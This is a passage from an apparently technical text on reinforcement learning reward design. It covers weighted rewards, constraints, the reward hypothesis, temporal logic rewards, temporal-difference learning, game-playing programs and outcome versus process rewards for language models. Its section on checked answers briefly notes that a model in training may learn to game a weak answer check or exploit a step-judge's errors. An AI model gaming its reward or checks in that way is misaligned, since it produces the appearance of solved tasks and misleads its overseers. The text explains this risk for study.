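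The weights also interact. At $a=6$, raising the fall penalty from 1 to 3 makes walking score highest again, with −2 against −2.2 for diving and −3 for standing. At $a=8$ no fall penalty helps, because standing outscores walking and neither involves a fall. The designer would have to notice that the energy weight is the problem, for example by reading it as an exchange rate between distance and energy. Setting $a=8$ means giving up 8 metres to save one kilojoule, which hardly anyone who wanted the robot to cross a room would accept.

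A designer can also check which differences a weight can overturn. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) concerns AI agents that search for documents before answering a question. It scores the answer from 0 to 1 and adds a bonus for useful retrieval, also from 0 to 1, with a weight of 0.25. A fully correct answer always outranks a worthless one, whatever the agent retrieved. The bonus can still reverse the order of closer answers. For example, an answer worth 0.5 with perfect retrieval scores 0.75 and beats an answer worth 0.7 with no useful retrieval. The researchers chose the weight after testing several on 3,840 saved attempts and counting how often the bonus reversed the order of two answers. A robot's designer could do the same with recorded trials. If that fails too, the designer can have a system learn the score from people's judgements.

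### Constraints as opposed to penalties

In the invented example, a limit of zero falls rules out the dive whatever the energy weight $a$, so the weight $b$ is no longer needed. The value of $a$ still matters, because walking scores higher than standing only when $a$ is below about 6.7.

Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, compare three ways of treating a risk $R$ alongside a cost $C$:

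- constraint: minimise $C$, subject to $R \le \delta$;
- penalty: minimise $C + \lambda R$;
- strict priority: minimise $R$ first, and use $C$ only to break ties.

In their illustration, an agent has to reach a target, and the straight route passes through part of an unsafe region. With the penalty method, the agent cuts through part of the region because the distance saved outweighs the risk. With strict priority, or a constraint with $\delta = 0$, the agent goes around the region.

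Constraints can also select behaviours that no weighted sum would. A fourth invented gait, a shuffle, covers 4 metres for 1.25 kJ without falling. It scores higher than walking only if $a$ is above 8, and higher than standing only if $a$ is below about 5.3, so no value of $a$ gives it the highest score. But if the battery allows only 1.5 kJ per trial, walking uses too much energy and the shuffle is the best choice that avoids a fall.

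If the 1.5 kJ limit applies to the average over many trials, the robot can do better by walking in two-thirds of them and standing still in the rest, which averages 6.7 metres. Shakerinava and colleagues note that the best policy under a constraint on averages may have to choose at random, and that it can depend on where the robot starts. They prove that strict priority avoids both complications under standard conditions.

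Strict priority also has a severe drawback. Any walk carries some risk of falling, perhaps one in a thousand. If standing still is even slightly safer, a robot that puts safety strictly first will never set off, however much progress it gives up. A constraint of exactly zero falls rules out walking as well. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that strict priority suits only aims that cannot be traded off, which may be less common in practice. For most robots, permitting a small risk is more sensible. The designer still has to choose a number, but "one fall in a thousand crossings" is easier to discuss and test than a penalty for each fall, expressed in metres of progress.

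### The reward hypothesis

So far the difficulty has been finding the right score, but a suitable score may not always exist. Sutton's reward hypothesis is that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number received over time.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out the conditions under which this is true. They start from a designer's preferences between histories, a history being everything observed and done from beginning to end, and between gambles over histories. The first four conditions come from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of rational choice:

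- Completeness: given any two options, the designer prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: a designer who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Independence: a preference for A over B survives if the same coin toss may replace either of them with C.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

If preferences meet these conditions, each history can be assigned a number, called its utility, so that gambles with higher average utility are preferred. The reward for each step can then be defined as the change in utility it brings. But that reward may depend on everything that has happened so far, which makes it hard to compute and to learn from. Reinforcement learning normally uses a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step.

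A fifth condition, temporal γ-indifference, closes the gap. Suppose that the same step $t$ comes before two different histories. The step may shrink the difference in value between them, but only by a factor $\gamma(t)$ that depends on the step and not on what follows. With all five conditions, the utility of a history $h$ that begins with $t$ is

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h),$$

which is the discounted return of the first section, with a discount that can vary from step to step. The result holds in both directions: a Markov reward of this kind exists if and only if the preferences meet all five conditions. Bowling and colleagues also provide a version for the proof-checking program Lean. The reward is unique except for its scale, so a reward of 7 has no meaning by itself. As Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, put it, the numbers get their meaning from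 the preferences they represent.

When a goal does not fit the hypothesis, the theorem lets us identify which axiom it violates. A requirement that a fall must never happen violates continuity, because no gamble that includes a fall, however unlikely, can be as good as a safe but dull result. A limit on average energy violates independence, as the invented gaits show. With a limit of 1.5 kJ, the designer prefers the shuffle to walking, because walking exceeds the limit. If a coin toss replaces either gait with standing still half the time, the shuffle gamble averages 2 metres, and the walking gamble averages 5 metres and 1.25 kJ, which is within the limit. The designer now prefers the walking gamble, which reverses the original preference.

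Such preferences can be reasonable. An average energy limit, for example, is an ordinary engineering requirement. A designer who has one can keep it as a constraint and use an algorithm that handles constraints, or replace it with a penalty on energy use and accept that the two are not equivalent.

### Tasks that no Markov reward captures

Abel and colleagues described a task as a set of acceptable policies and asked whether some Markov reward would make exactly those policies optimal.

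Their smallest interesting example has two states and two actions. The task is to use a different action in each state, and it doesn't matter which action goes with which state. Suppose that the system alternates between the states whatever it does. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be the total discounted rewards from always using action 1 or 2 in the first state, and $y_1$ and $y_2$ those for the second. The acceptable policies are worth $x_1+y_2$ and $x_2+y_1$, and the unacceptable ones $x_1+y_1$ and $x_2+y_2$. Both pairs have the same sum, so the acceptable policies can't both be worth more than both unacceptable ones. For example, if each acceptable policy is worth 10, the unacceptable ones add up to 20, so at least one of them is worth 10 or more.

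The same thing happens on a grid if the task is to keep moving in one direction and any of the four directions is allowed. In each square, every direction is correct under one of the acceptable policies. A reward based only on the square and the current move cannot depend on whether the robot has just turned.

Such cases also arose when Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies for small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some sets had no suitable reward. The share with a suitable reward fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. The paper also gives an efficient method that compares each acceptable policy with those that differ from it in a single action, and either finds a reward or reports that none exists. The method needs a list of the acceptable policies, which is feasible for a small grid but not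 for a robot with 29 joints. More important for robot designers, the paper also shows that a task may have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them.

The usual fix is to enlarge the state. If the grid robot also observes its previous move, a reward can penalise turning. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) uses the example of a robot that must visit a coffee machine and then an office. Arriving at the office should earn 1 after a visit to the coffee machine and 0 otherwise, so the robot's position alone does not determine the reward. A reward machine adds the missing memory with a small diagram of stages, here "no coffee yet", "has coffee" and "done". The reward then depends on the stage as well as the latest step, and standard learning algorithms work again. Ordinary reward machines output fixed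 numbers, so they cannot represent noisy rewards, a limitation that *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) addresses.

Adding memory restores the fifth of Bowling and colleagues' conditions, but a goal that violated continuity or independence before will still violate that condition.

### One number or several

In *Reward is Enough* (2021), Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton made the much broader claim that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving to maximise reward. They did not see competing aims as a problem, because a single number can represent a weighted combination of them. They also expected a solution to the general problem to cover special cases such as multiple objectives.

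Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, replied that a list of rewards is the more general case, because a single reward is a list of length one. They granted that a game such as Go may have one clearly defined objective, but argued that an agent in less restricted settings has several, and that weighted sums miss some of the good compromises, as with the shuffle. They also pointed to animals, which can put up with hunger for hours but must respond to pain sooner, and argued that maximising a single number increases the risk of unsafe behaviour.

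Their argument about compromises counts against weighted sums, but not against all single-number scores. At the end of a trial, a designer could reward the robot for its distance only if it had used less than 1.5 kJ. This single score would rank the shuffle above walking, as long as the state included the energy used so far. Strict priority is harder because no single number represents it over all gambles, but Shakerinava and colleagues allow that a single number may be enough for a specific task in a known and fixed environment. With only the three original gaits, for instance, a large enough $b$ always ranks the dive last.

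Keeping the quantities separate is more clearly useful when aims change. Vamplew and colleagues note that an agent that learns about each reward separately can adapt almost immediately to new priorities. If the robot's records contain only total scores, nobody can recalculate them when electricity becomes more expensive. Separate rewards can also express more than a single reward can. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that, for any set of acceptable deterministic policies, some list of Markov rewards can characterise that set. In the two-state task, one reward could count uses of action 1 and another could count uses of action 2, with a minimum for each.

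A deeper objection is that some aims may not be comparable. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis must reject incomparable goals. Bowling and colleagues mention justice and mercy as possible examples, and distinguish having no preference between two things from being indifferent. This is less of a worry for a walking robot, because any robot put to work will strike some balance between scuffed walls and late arrivals, even if its designer may dislike comparing them. The dispute about intelligence in general remains open, because showing that a reward can express a goal does not show that maximising it would produce every ability that people call intelligence.

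### Stating the task in temporal logic

Weights are awkward partly because many requirements are not quantities. "Always avoid the stairs and eventually reach the door" describes a sequence of events that either happens or doesn't. Temporal logic is a formal language for such statements, first used to specify how computer systems should behave. It combines simple statements about the state using "and", "or" and "not", and adds operators for time, such as "always", "eventually", "next" and "until".

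Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, translate three standard control exercises. Balancing a pole on a cart is "always up", and driving an underpowered car out of a valley is "eventually at the goal". Swinging a pendulum upright and keeping it there is "eventually always up". (LTL stands for linear temporal logic, the version they study.)

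A formula can serve directly as a reward, with 1 if the robot satisfies it and 0 if not. Li and colleagues wanted a more informative number, so they calculated the margin by which a trial satisfies or violates the formula. For "always", this is the worst margin at any point in the trial, and for "eventually" it is the best. When two requirements are joined with "and", the score is the smaller of their two margins.

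Suppose that the walking robot must always keep its pelvis above 0.5 metres and eventually come within 0.2 metres of the wall. At three moments its pelvis is at heights $h$ of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.7 metres, and its distances $d$ from the wall are 3, 1 and 0.05 metres. The score is

$$\rho = \min\Big(\min_t\,(h_t - 0.5),\ \max_t\,(0.2 - d_t)\Big) = \min(0.1,\ 0.15) = 0.1.$$

A positive score means success. If the pelvis drops to 0.2 metres at the second moment, the score becomes −0.3, no matter how close the robot gets to the wall. Unlike in a weighted sum, progress cannot compensate for a fall.

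Li and colleagues tested this on a simulated arm with three joints. When the arm had to reach one goal and avoid two obstacles, a carefully tuned distance reward did about as well as the formula. When it had to visit three goals in a fixed order, the formula did considerably better, and the arm learned nothing useful from a simple reward of fixed points for success and failure. They also taught a real robot to put bread in a toaster. The formula required the robot never to hit the table or toaster, and to keep its gripper closed until it reached the slot and open afterwards. The robot learned a much better policy from the formula than from a hand-made reward whose three weights they had tuned. They judged all the methods by the formula's margin, which favours the method trained on it, though a positive margin guarantees that the robot did what they had specified.

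Taking the smaller of two margins does not entirely remove the need for weights, because the comparison depends on the margins' units. Li and colleagues had to rescale the gripper's margin to match the others. The minimum can also hide progress, because getting closer to the wall does not raise the score while the pelvis height has the smallest margin. Zhao and Campos acknowledge this weakness in their own system.

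Li and colleagues' score also comes only at the end, since it depends on the whole trial. Zhao and Campos convert the formula into a diagram of stages, much like a reward machine, and give rewards along the way. *Do It for HER* (2026) extends the approach to first-order temporal logic, a richer language, where the same difficulty arises because rewards still depend on history.

### Goals without a deadline

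A formula also lets designers ask whether a robot can learn the task with any guarantee. The usual standard, "probably approximately correct", requires the learned policy to be nearly the best, with high probability and in any environment, after a number of trials that the designer can calculate in advance.

Yang and colleagues prove that this is possible only for formulas that can be decided within a known, finite number of steps, such as "stay up for 100 steps". This excludes "always stay up" and "eventually reach the door".

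Their explanation uses two possible environments that differ only in which of two actions can lead to the goal. The learner does not know which environment it is in. For an invented version of the same problem, picture a robot in front of two buttons. One button opens a door with probability $p$ at each press, and the other drops the robot into a pit with the same probability. Otherwise nothing happens. The robot doesn't know which is which, and until something happens the two are indistinguishable, so it can only guess. The chance of seeing anything in $N$ presses is at most $1-(1-p)^N$. To be wrong with probability no greater than $\delta$, where $\delta$ is below one half, the robot needs at least

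$$N \ge \frac{\log(2\delta)}{\log(1-p)}$$

presses. For $\delta = 0.05$ that means about 2,300 presses if $p$ is one in a thousand, and 2.3 million if it is one in a million. Since nobody knows $p$, no number of presses is certain to be enough. A deadline removes the problem, because a door that opens once in a million presses hardly affects the chance of getting through within a hundred. When Yang and colleagues ran existing algorithms on this kind of environment, the number of samples needed did rise steeply as $p$ fell.

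The remedy restricts the walking robot very little. "Reach the far wall within 20 seconds" limits it to 1,000 decisions, and a robot that takes longer is probably not much use. However, the positive half of the theorem covers only environments with a finite number of states, and the number of trials it allows for grows with the number of states. It therefore gives little practical assurance for a machine with 29 continuously moving joints.

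Where a deadline would distort the task, the designer can assume something about the environment, such as a lower limit on $p$, or accept a weaker guarantee. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) describes earlier work that took the first approach, choosing the discount factor based on assumptions about the unknown environment. Palasamudram and colleagues accept a weaker guarantee. Their algorithm works in stages, trying values of a half, then a quarter, then an eighth for the smallest probability in the environment, and tightening its error tolerance at the same rate. They prove that, with probability one, every policy after some stage is exactly optimal. But that stage depends on the unknown probabilities, so the designer cannot tell when the algorithm has reached it.

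## Learning from the final result alone

The simplest score a designer can write comes only once, after a whole game of chess or all 1,000 of the walking robot's decisions. Some of those decisions helped, some did harm and many made no difference. Researchers call the problem of telling them apart credit assignment. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes it as dividing credit and blame among everything that led to the final reward.

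Arthur Samuel ran into the credit assignment problem in the 1950s with a program that learned draughts. *Learning by State Recurrence Detection*, by Rosen, Goodwin and Vidal, retells his example of a player who captures three pieces in one turn. It is easy to credit the rules that produced the capture, but much harder to find the earlier moves that made it possible.

One crude answer is to credit every move of a won game and blame every move of a lost one. This works over many games because good moves turn up in more wins than bad ones do. But if one move leads to a win 51 per cent of the time and another 50 per cent, a player needs roughly 20,000 games with each to tell them apart with reasonable confidence.

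### Temporal-difference learning

A learner can do better by predicting the result as it goes along. A chess player who loses her queen on move 12 doesn't have to wait for checkmate to know that something went wrong, because her expectation of winning drops at once. Temporal-difference learning uses such changes in expectation. It keeps an estimate $V$ of the value of each state, and after every step it adjusts the estimate for the state just left:

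$$V(s_t) \leftarrow V(s_t) + \alpha\,\big[\,r_{t+1} + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)\,\big].$$

The step size $\alpha$ sets how far the estimate moves, and the quantity in brackets is the temporal-difference error. Barto, Sutton and Watkins, in *Sequential Decision Problems and Neural Networks*, point out that this update is the usual supervised learning rule with $r_{t+1} + \gamma V(s_{t+1})$ in place of the correct answer. The learner builds this target from the reward it has just received and its own estimate of the next state's value.

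Suppose a game always passes through states A, B and C, and then ends in a win worth 1. The step size is 0.5, there is no discount, and all estimates start at zero.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first game | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After game 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| After game 2 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| After game 3 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.875 |

In the first game, the steps from A to B and from B to C bring no reward and lead to states with an estimate of zero, so the estimates for A and B stay at zero. The last step has an error of 1, and half of that is added to C's estimate, raising it to 0.5. In the second game, the step from B leads to C, whose estimate is now 0.5, so B's estimate rises to 0.25, and C's then rises to 0.75. A's estimate first rises in the third game. With more games, all three estimates approach 1, which is correct because this game always ends in a win.

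Each game carries information about the win back by only one state. If the robot kept a separate estimate for each of 1,000 states as it crossed the room, the estimate for the first would stay at zero until the 1,000th successful crossing. A neural network does better, because changing one estimate also changes the estimates for similar states. The usual remedy is to apply each error to earlier states as well, multiplying its weight by $\lambda$ for each step back. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the first game alone would set A, B and C to 0.125, 0.25 and 0.5. With $\lambda = 1$, the error would apply in full to every earlier state, and all three estimates would become 0.5.

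In this chain, $\lambda = 1$ is the fastest choice because the result never varies. It can do worse when luck plays a part. Suppose a player has reached a position hundreds of times and won 30 per cent of those games. She then reaches it from a position she has never seen, and happens to win. Learning from the result pulls the estimate for the new position towards 1. Temporal-difference learning with $\lambda = 0$ pulls it towards 0.3, which is probably much closer to the truth. Barto and colleagues cite a finding of Sutton's, which they call surprising, that a target combining a few actual rewards with an estimate of the rest is often a better guide to the expected return than the actual return is.

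The learned value function provides much of the step-by-step feedback that a reference trajectory would otherwise give. Once the estimates are roughly right, every step produces an error with a size and a sign. If the robot stumbles from a state worth 0.875 into one from which it always falls, the error at that step is −0.875, however long the trial still has to run. Like any score, though, the error doesn't specify which joint should have moved where, and early in training the estimates may be badly wrong.

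### Q-learning

Values for states are enough to choose a chess move, because the rules determine which position each move leads to and a program can compare them. A robot usually has no such rules for its joints. Q-learning does without them by estimating the return for each pair of a state and an action. In the notation used here, the rule that Sutton and colleagues give is

$$Q(s_t,a_t) \leftarrow Q(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\,\big[\,r_{t+1} + \gamma \max_b Q(s_{t+1},b) - Q(s_t,a_t)\,\big].$$

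Suppose the estimate for stepping left is 0.2, and the step brings no reward and leads to a state where the better action is worth 0.8 and the other 0.1. With a step size of 0.5 and no discount, the estimate rises to 0.5. The rule uses the 0.8 even if the robot then tries the poorer action, so trying a poor action does not lower the estimate for the step before it.

Watkins, whose notation gave the method its name, proved that the estimates converge to the correct values with probability one if the learner keeps trying every action in every state and the step size shrinks at a suitable rate. The simplest way to keep trying every action is to usually take the one with the highest estimate and occasionally a random one. The proof covers a finite number of states and actions, with a table that stores one estimate for each state-action pair. When Sutton and colleagues wrote in 1992, nobody knew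 how far the proof extended to neural networks, which the walking robot would need instead of a table.

### A pole balancer that learned from its failures

*Neuronlike adaptive elements that can solve difficult learning control problems* (Barto, Sutton and Anderson, 1983) describes an early success. The learning system had to balance a pole hinged to a cart on a short track by pushing the cart left or right with a fixed force. It received only a failure signal when the pole fell past a critical angle or the cart hit the end of the track, although an engineer could easily have supplied a setpoint (pole upright, cart in the middle).

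The system had one part that chose the pushes and another, called the adaptive critic, that learned to predict the discounted penalty for failure. With a discount factor of 0.95, for example, a penalty of 1 for falling counts as −0.60 if the fall is ten steps away and −0.006 if it is a hundred steps away. A push that took the cart into a safer state therefore raised the prediction towards zero immediately, and the part that chose the pushes could learn from the rise without waiting for the next fall.

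Before the end of its 100th trial, the system was balancing the pole for more than 60,000 steps. Rosen and colleagues later repeated the experiment with and without the critic, in ten runs of 100 trials each. After 100 trials, the controller that learned only at the moment of failure lasted an average of 1,578 steps. The controller with the critic averaged 131,297 steps, about 83 times as long. These averages are rough because they stopped every trial at 500,000 steps and assumed that a run that had reached this limit twice in a row would keep reaching it, but the gap is much too wide for this to explain it.

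The learner's designers had helped it by dividing the cart's position and speed, and the pole's angle and turning rate, into ranges. It therefore had to learn what to do in only a modest number of situations, which it visited again and again.

### Backgammon and chess

Backgammon has more than $10^{20}$ positions, so a program can't visit each one repeatedly. Tesauro's TD-Gammon used a neural network to estimate how a game would end from the number of pieces at each location. To choose a move, it scored the position that each legal move would produce and picked the best one for the side to play. It played both sides and made a temporal-difference update after every move. It used the actual result only at the end of the game, in place of the next estimate in the update formula.

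The network started with random weights, so both sides played at random. A game could last several thousand moves, compared with 50 to 60 when people play. Within a few thousand games the network learned to hit the opponent's exposed pieces and to protect its own. After 200,000 games the best of these networks played about as well as Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from recorded expert games and won a computer championship in 1989.

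Tesauro then gave the network Neurogammon's hand-made descriptions of positions as well. The program no longer learned from the raw board alone, though its only reward was still the result of the game. Version 1.0 lost a net 13 points in 51 games against leading players in 1991. Version 2.1, which had more training and looked a short way ahead, finished one point behind the former world champion Bill Robertie after 40 games.

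The program also changed how people play certain opening rolls. Experts had chosen one move almost without exception for 30 years, but it virtually disappeared from tournaments after the program chose a different one. If Tesauro had asked those experts for a target path, they would have supplied the weaker move.

TD-Gammon's estimates were often wrong by a tenth of a point or more, although the differences between good moves may be much smaller. Tesauro argues that the network could still choose well because the positions a player compares are very similar, so it misjudges them all by about the same amount. If two positions are worth 0.30 and 0.25 points and the network overrates both by 0.1, it still picks the better one.

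Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, went back to the bare board. Their program, AlphaZero, has a neural network with parameters $\theta$ that takes a position and outputs a probability for each move, $\mathbf{p}$, and an estimate of the result, $v$. Before each training move, the program ran 800 simulated continuations that favoured moves the network rated highly. The share of simulations that went to each move gave a new set of probabilities, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$. At the end of the game the result $z$ was −1, 0 or +1, and training reduced

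$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\,\|\theta\|^2.$$

The term $(z-v)^2$ pulls the estimate towards the final result, whereas TD-Gammon pulled each estimate towards the next one. The term with $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ pulls the network's move probabilities towards those from the search, and the last term keeps the parameters small.

AlphaZero had a target for every move, and it made all of those targets itself. If the network gives a move a probability of 10 per cent and the search, which looks further ahead, gives it 60 per cent, the network's figure is 50 percentage points below its target. A coach gives the same kind of correction by moving a pupil's arm. The search can correct the network because the program knows the rules exactly and can try out a move without playing it.

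AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess against itself in nine hours, using 5,000 specialised processors to play and 64 to train the network. After four hours it was stronger than Stockfish, a champion program whose evaluation function experts had refined by hand. In a 100-game match with one minute per move, AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. It examined 80,000 positions a second, while Stockfish examined 70 million.

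The same algorithm also learned Go and shogi (Japanese chess), with a separate network for each. Each network's skill is limited to the game it trained on. *Learning to Play* (2026) notes, for example, that a network trained on chess cannot play Go well.

### Games with hidden information

In backgammon and chess, both players can see the whole board. In games where some information is hidden, a system learning by self-play may cycle through the same strategies. For example, if a learner playing rock-paper-scissors against itself favours rock, it will learn to play paper, then scissors, and then rock again.

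This was one reason why programs took so long to beat the best players at Stratego, a board game in which each player hides the identity of 40 pieces. An earlier industrial project spent millions of dollars on computing without surpassing the best human players. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, damped the cycles by restraining the policy strongly early in training, when its changes were large, and relaxing the restraint as the changes became smaller. They also trained a network to guess the opponent's hidden pieces, so that the program could search ahead. Training cost a few thousand dollars. The program then beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated player in the game's history, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss. It did not adapt to him, and he had three weeks to look for its weaknesses.

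Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, asked how little a designer has to add to the result. In Generals.io, two players spread armies across a grid and try to capture each other's base, seeing only the squares around their own territory. The reward was +1 for winning and −1 for losing, and the network learned by playing against its current self. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, it beat the two strongest human players by 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18.

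An earlier agent by Straka and Schmid had used expert games, intermediate rewards and a population of opponents, and reached only the top 25. A much faster simulator made the simpler method practical. It plays more than 40 million turns a second on one processor, while the earlier one managed about 3,500 on a 12-core machine. The researchers' one concession was to begin training with the two bases close together, because random play almost never captures a distant one.

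Straka and colleagues also used the value function to choose which moves to train the program on. A move's advantage is how much better or worse it turned out than the value function predicted. They trained only on the moves with the largest advantages, positive or negative, which halved the computation needed for each round of training.

### Why games suit this method

Most of these programs needed millions of results, which are easy to generate in a game. Simulated chess has the same rules as chess on a physical board, whereas a simulated robot only approximates a real one. Tesauro warned in 1995 that work on robots or financial trading might lose this advantage. The score in a game is also exact, because the rules define a win.

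Self-play also provides an opponent of the right strength. A beginner who plays only against a champion loses every game and learns little from the results about which moves were better. Two copies of the same program each win about half of the decided games, so the learner can keep using the results to tell good play from bad, and the opponent gets stronger whenever the learner does. The walking robot's floor does not become more difficult as the robot improves, so a designer has to provide a harder one.

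A system may not learn well from self-play even though its opponent is always equally strong. Tesauro thought self-play worked in backgammon partly because of the dice, which lead the players into a wide range of positions and help bring even a random game to an end. Without dice, two copies of a system may keep to a narrow set of positions and develop a very poor strategy that happens to work against itself. AlphaZero's training therefore added random noise to the search and counted chess games that went on too long as draws.

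### Language models and checked answers

Today's largest use of learning from the final result is in training language models, the programs behind chatbots. A language model writes a text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one. In the terms of reinforcement learning, the text so far is the state, the next token is the action, and the model is the policy. For a mathematics problem $x$ with an answer $y$, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the reward as

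$$R_{\text{out}}(x,y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if a checking program accepts } y,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

For programming tasks, the check may run the code on a set of tests. A solution of 1,000 tokens that earns a single 0 or 1 poses the same credit assignment problem as the robot's 1,000 decisions. The check must also be hard to pass without solving the task, since the model will learn to produce whatever passes.

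A widely used method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), solves the problem without a value function. The model writes several answers to the same question, and each answer's reward $r_i$ is compared with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

Suppose that 2 of 8 answers are correct. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct answer gets $0.75/0.433 \approx +1.73$, and each wrong one gets $-0.25/0.433 \approx -0.58$. Training makes every token of a correct answer more likely and every token of a wrong one less likely, in proportion to these numbers. If only 1 of the 8 is correct, it gets about +2.65, so a rare success has a stronger effect. If none or all of the eight are correct, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question.

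This is the crude method from the beginning of the section, which credits everything in a success and blames everything in a failure, but comparing the answers makes it more useful. If all eight answers open with the same line, that line gets a total of $2 \times 1.73 - 6 \times 0.58$, which is zero apart from rounding, so it is neither encouraged nor discouraged. A step that appears in both correct answers and in two of the wrong ones gets about +2.3. But within a single correct answer, a harmless mistake receives as much credit as the step that solved the problem, and only further groups of answers can distinguish the two.

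Much of this work builds on DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek described in January 2025. Its researchers first trained a version called R1-Zero from a general language model, using only reinforcement learning and giving it no worked solutions to imitate at this stage. Simple rules rewarded the model for a correct final answer and for following a required layout. On problems from a 2024 American mathematics competition, the share it answered correctly at the first attempt rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent. Its solutions also became longer, and it began to go back and check its own steps, although no rule rewarded checking. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed languages, so for R1 itself the company added a stage of training on selected examples before the reinforcement learning.

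AlphaZero's first moves were random, and it won games because its opponent was equally bad. A mathematics problem does not get easier for a weak solver, and random tokens would practically never form a correct solution. R1-Zero started from a general model that had already learned from a vast amount of human writing and could solve some of the problems before the rewards began, so reinforcement learning had successes to reinforce.

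### Scoring the answer or the steps

A reader can judge a mathematical solution step by step, so the designer could reward each correct step (a process reward) instead of the final answer (an outcome reward). *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), citing studies from 2022 and 2024, argues that process rewards work substantially better because they show where a solution went wrong. It adds that step scores are expensive to collect and hard to define when nobody can tell whether an intermediate step is correct.

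Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, compared a process reward with a reward for the answer, using a very small language model (half a billion parameters) and school arithmetic problems that came with worked solutions. The process reward was the share of the model's steps that matched a calculation in the worked solution, less a penalty if the model wrote more than one and a half times as many steps as that solution. Some runs mixed the two rewards. The table gives accuracy on 1,319 test problems and, for a sample of 45, the share of solutions with sound reasoning from start to finish.

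| Reward | Correct answers | Sound reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Steps only | 63.7% | 22% |
| 90% steps, 10% answer | 61.1% | 60% |
| 50% steps, 50% answer | 57.4% | not given |
| 10% steps, 90% answer | 49.3% | not given |
| Answer only | 53.8% | 40% |
| No training | 33.1% | 56% |

Scoring the steps gave 10 percentage points more correct answers than scoring the answer. However, the model trained on steps alone had the lowest share of sound solutions in the table, which contradicts Palandye and colleagues' claim that scoring the steps also led to more valid reasoning. The model tended to write too many steps, some repeated or contradictory, which makes sense when each matching step adds to the score. A 10 per cent weight on the answer went with far better reasoning and slightly lower accuracy, though 45 problems are too few to put much trust in the exact percentages.

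A weak model would benefit because, when all its answers to a question are wrong, the outcome reward scores them the same, but the process reward can still score a solution with three good steps out of four above one with a single good step. A stronger model produces more groups of answers that include both right and wrong ones, so the benefit may well shrink. The experiment doesn't show whether this happens, because it tested only one tiny model on easy problems.

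The process reward in this experiment was also close to a reference trajectory, because it was higher when the model stayed near solution steps that somebody had written out. A model that solved a problem by a different valid route would score badly on the steps even though its answer was fully correct. Problems that nobody has solved have no written steps to compare against.

The alternative is to train another model to judge steps. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that such a judge can be biased and that the model in training may learn to exploit its mistakes, while a trustworthy check of the final answer is hard to game. DeepSeek's researchers had already tried and abandoned step-judging models for R1, partly for this reason and partly because the benefit was too small to justify the extra computation. *VeriGate* accepts that step scores are useful and tries to add them while keeping the reliability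 of the answer check.

Final results can also train a model to judge individual steps. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, had a model read solutions, label each step as right or wrong, and then predict whether the final answer was correct. The reward depended only on this last prediction. Finding a faulty step helps to predict a wrong answer, so the model became better at labelling steps without being given any step labels. After training on 3,200 solutions whose final answers had been marked, a model with 4 billion parameters performed strongly on a standard test of finding errors. The pole balancer's critic had learned in much the same way 43 years earlier, using the signal that the pole had fallen to learn to judge each push.

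## Reaching an end state that chance never reaches

A learner can improve from results only if some attempts turn out better than others. The pole balancer failed in every early trial, but some trials lasted longer, and R1-Zero could already solve some of its problems. *A Single Goal is All You Need* (Liu, Tang and Eysenbach, 2024) uses three simulated robot-arm tasks that give a beginner no such variation: putting a lid on a box, moving a block from one bin to another, and pushing a peg into a hole. An arm moving at random never succeeded at any of them in 75 million steps, or 600,000 episodes (complete attempts), so the chance of success in one episode is very probably below 1 in 200,000.

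A reward of 1 for success would have been 0 in every one of those episodes, and a value function trained on it would predict zero everywhere. Designers usually respond by adding dense rewards for partial progress. However, a description of the end state already holds more information than a yes or no. "Block in the left bin" is a state like those the robot passes through, so a learner can relate it to states that the robot has reached. A goal-conditioned policy takes the desired end state $g$ as a second input:

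$$a_t = \pi(s_t, g).$$

One network then serves many goals, and practice at reaching one state can help with another.

### Relabelling failed attempts

For example, a robot on a tiled floor might start at tile (0, 0) with the goal of reaching tile (3, 0). If it moves east once and north twice, it ends at (1, 2). The learner then stores the episode twice, once with the original goal and once with (1, 2) as the goal.

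| Tile before the move | Move | Reward if the goal is (3, 0) | Reward if the goal is (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | East | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | North | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | North | 0 | 1 |

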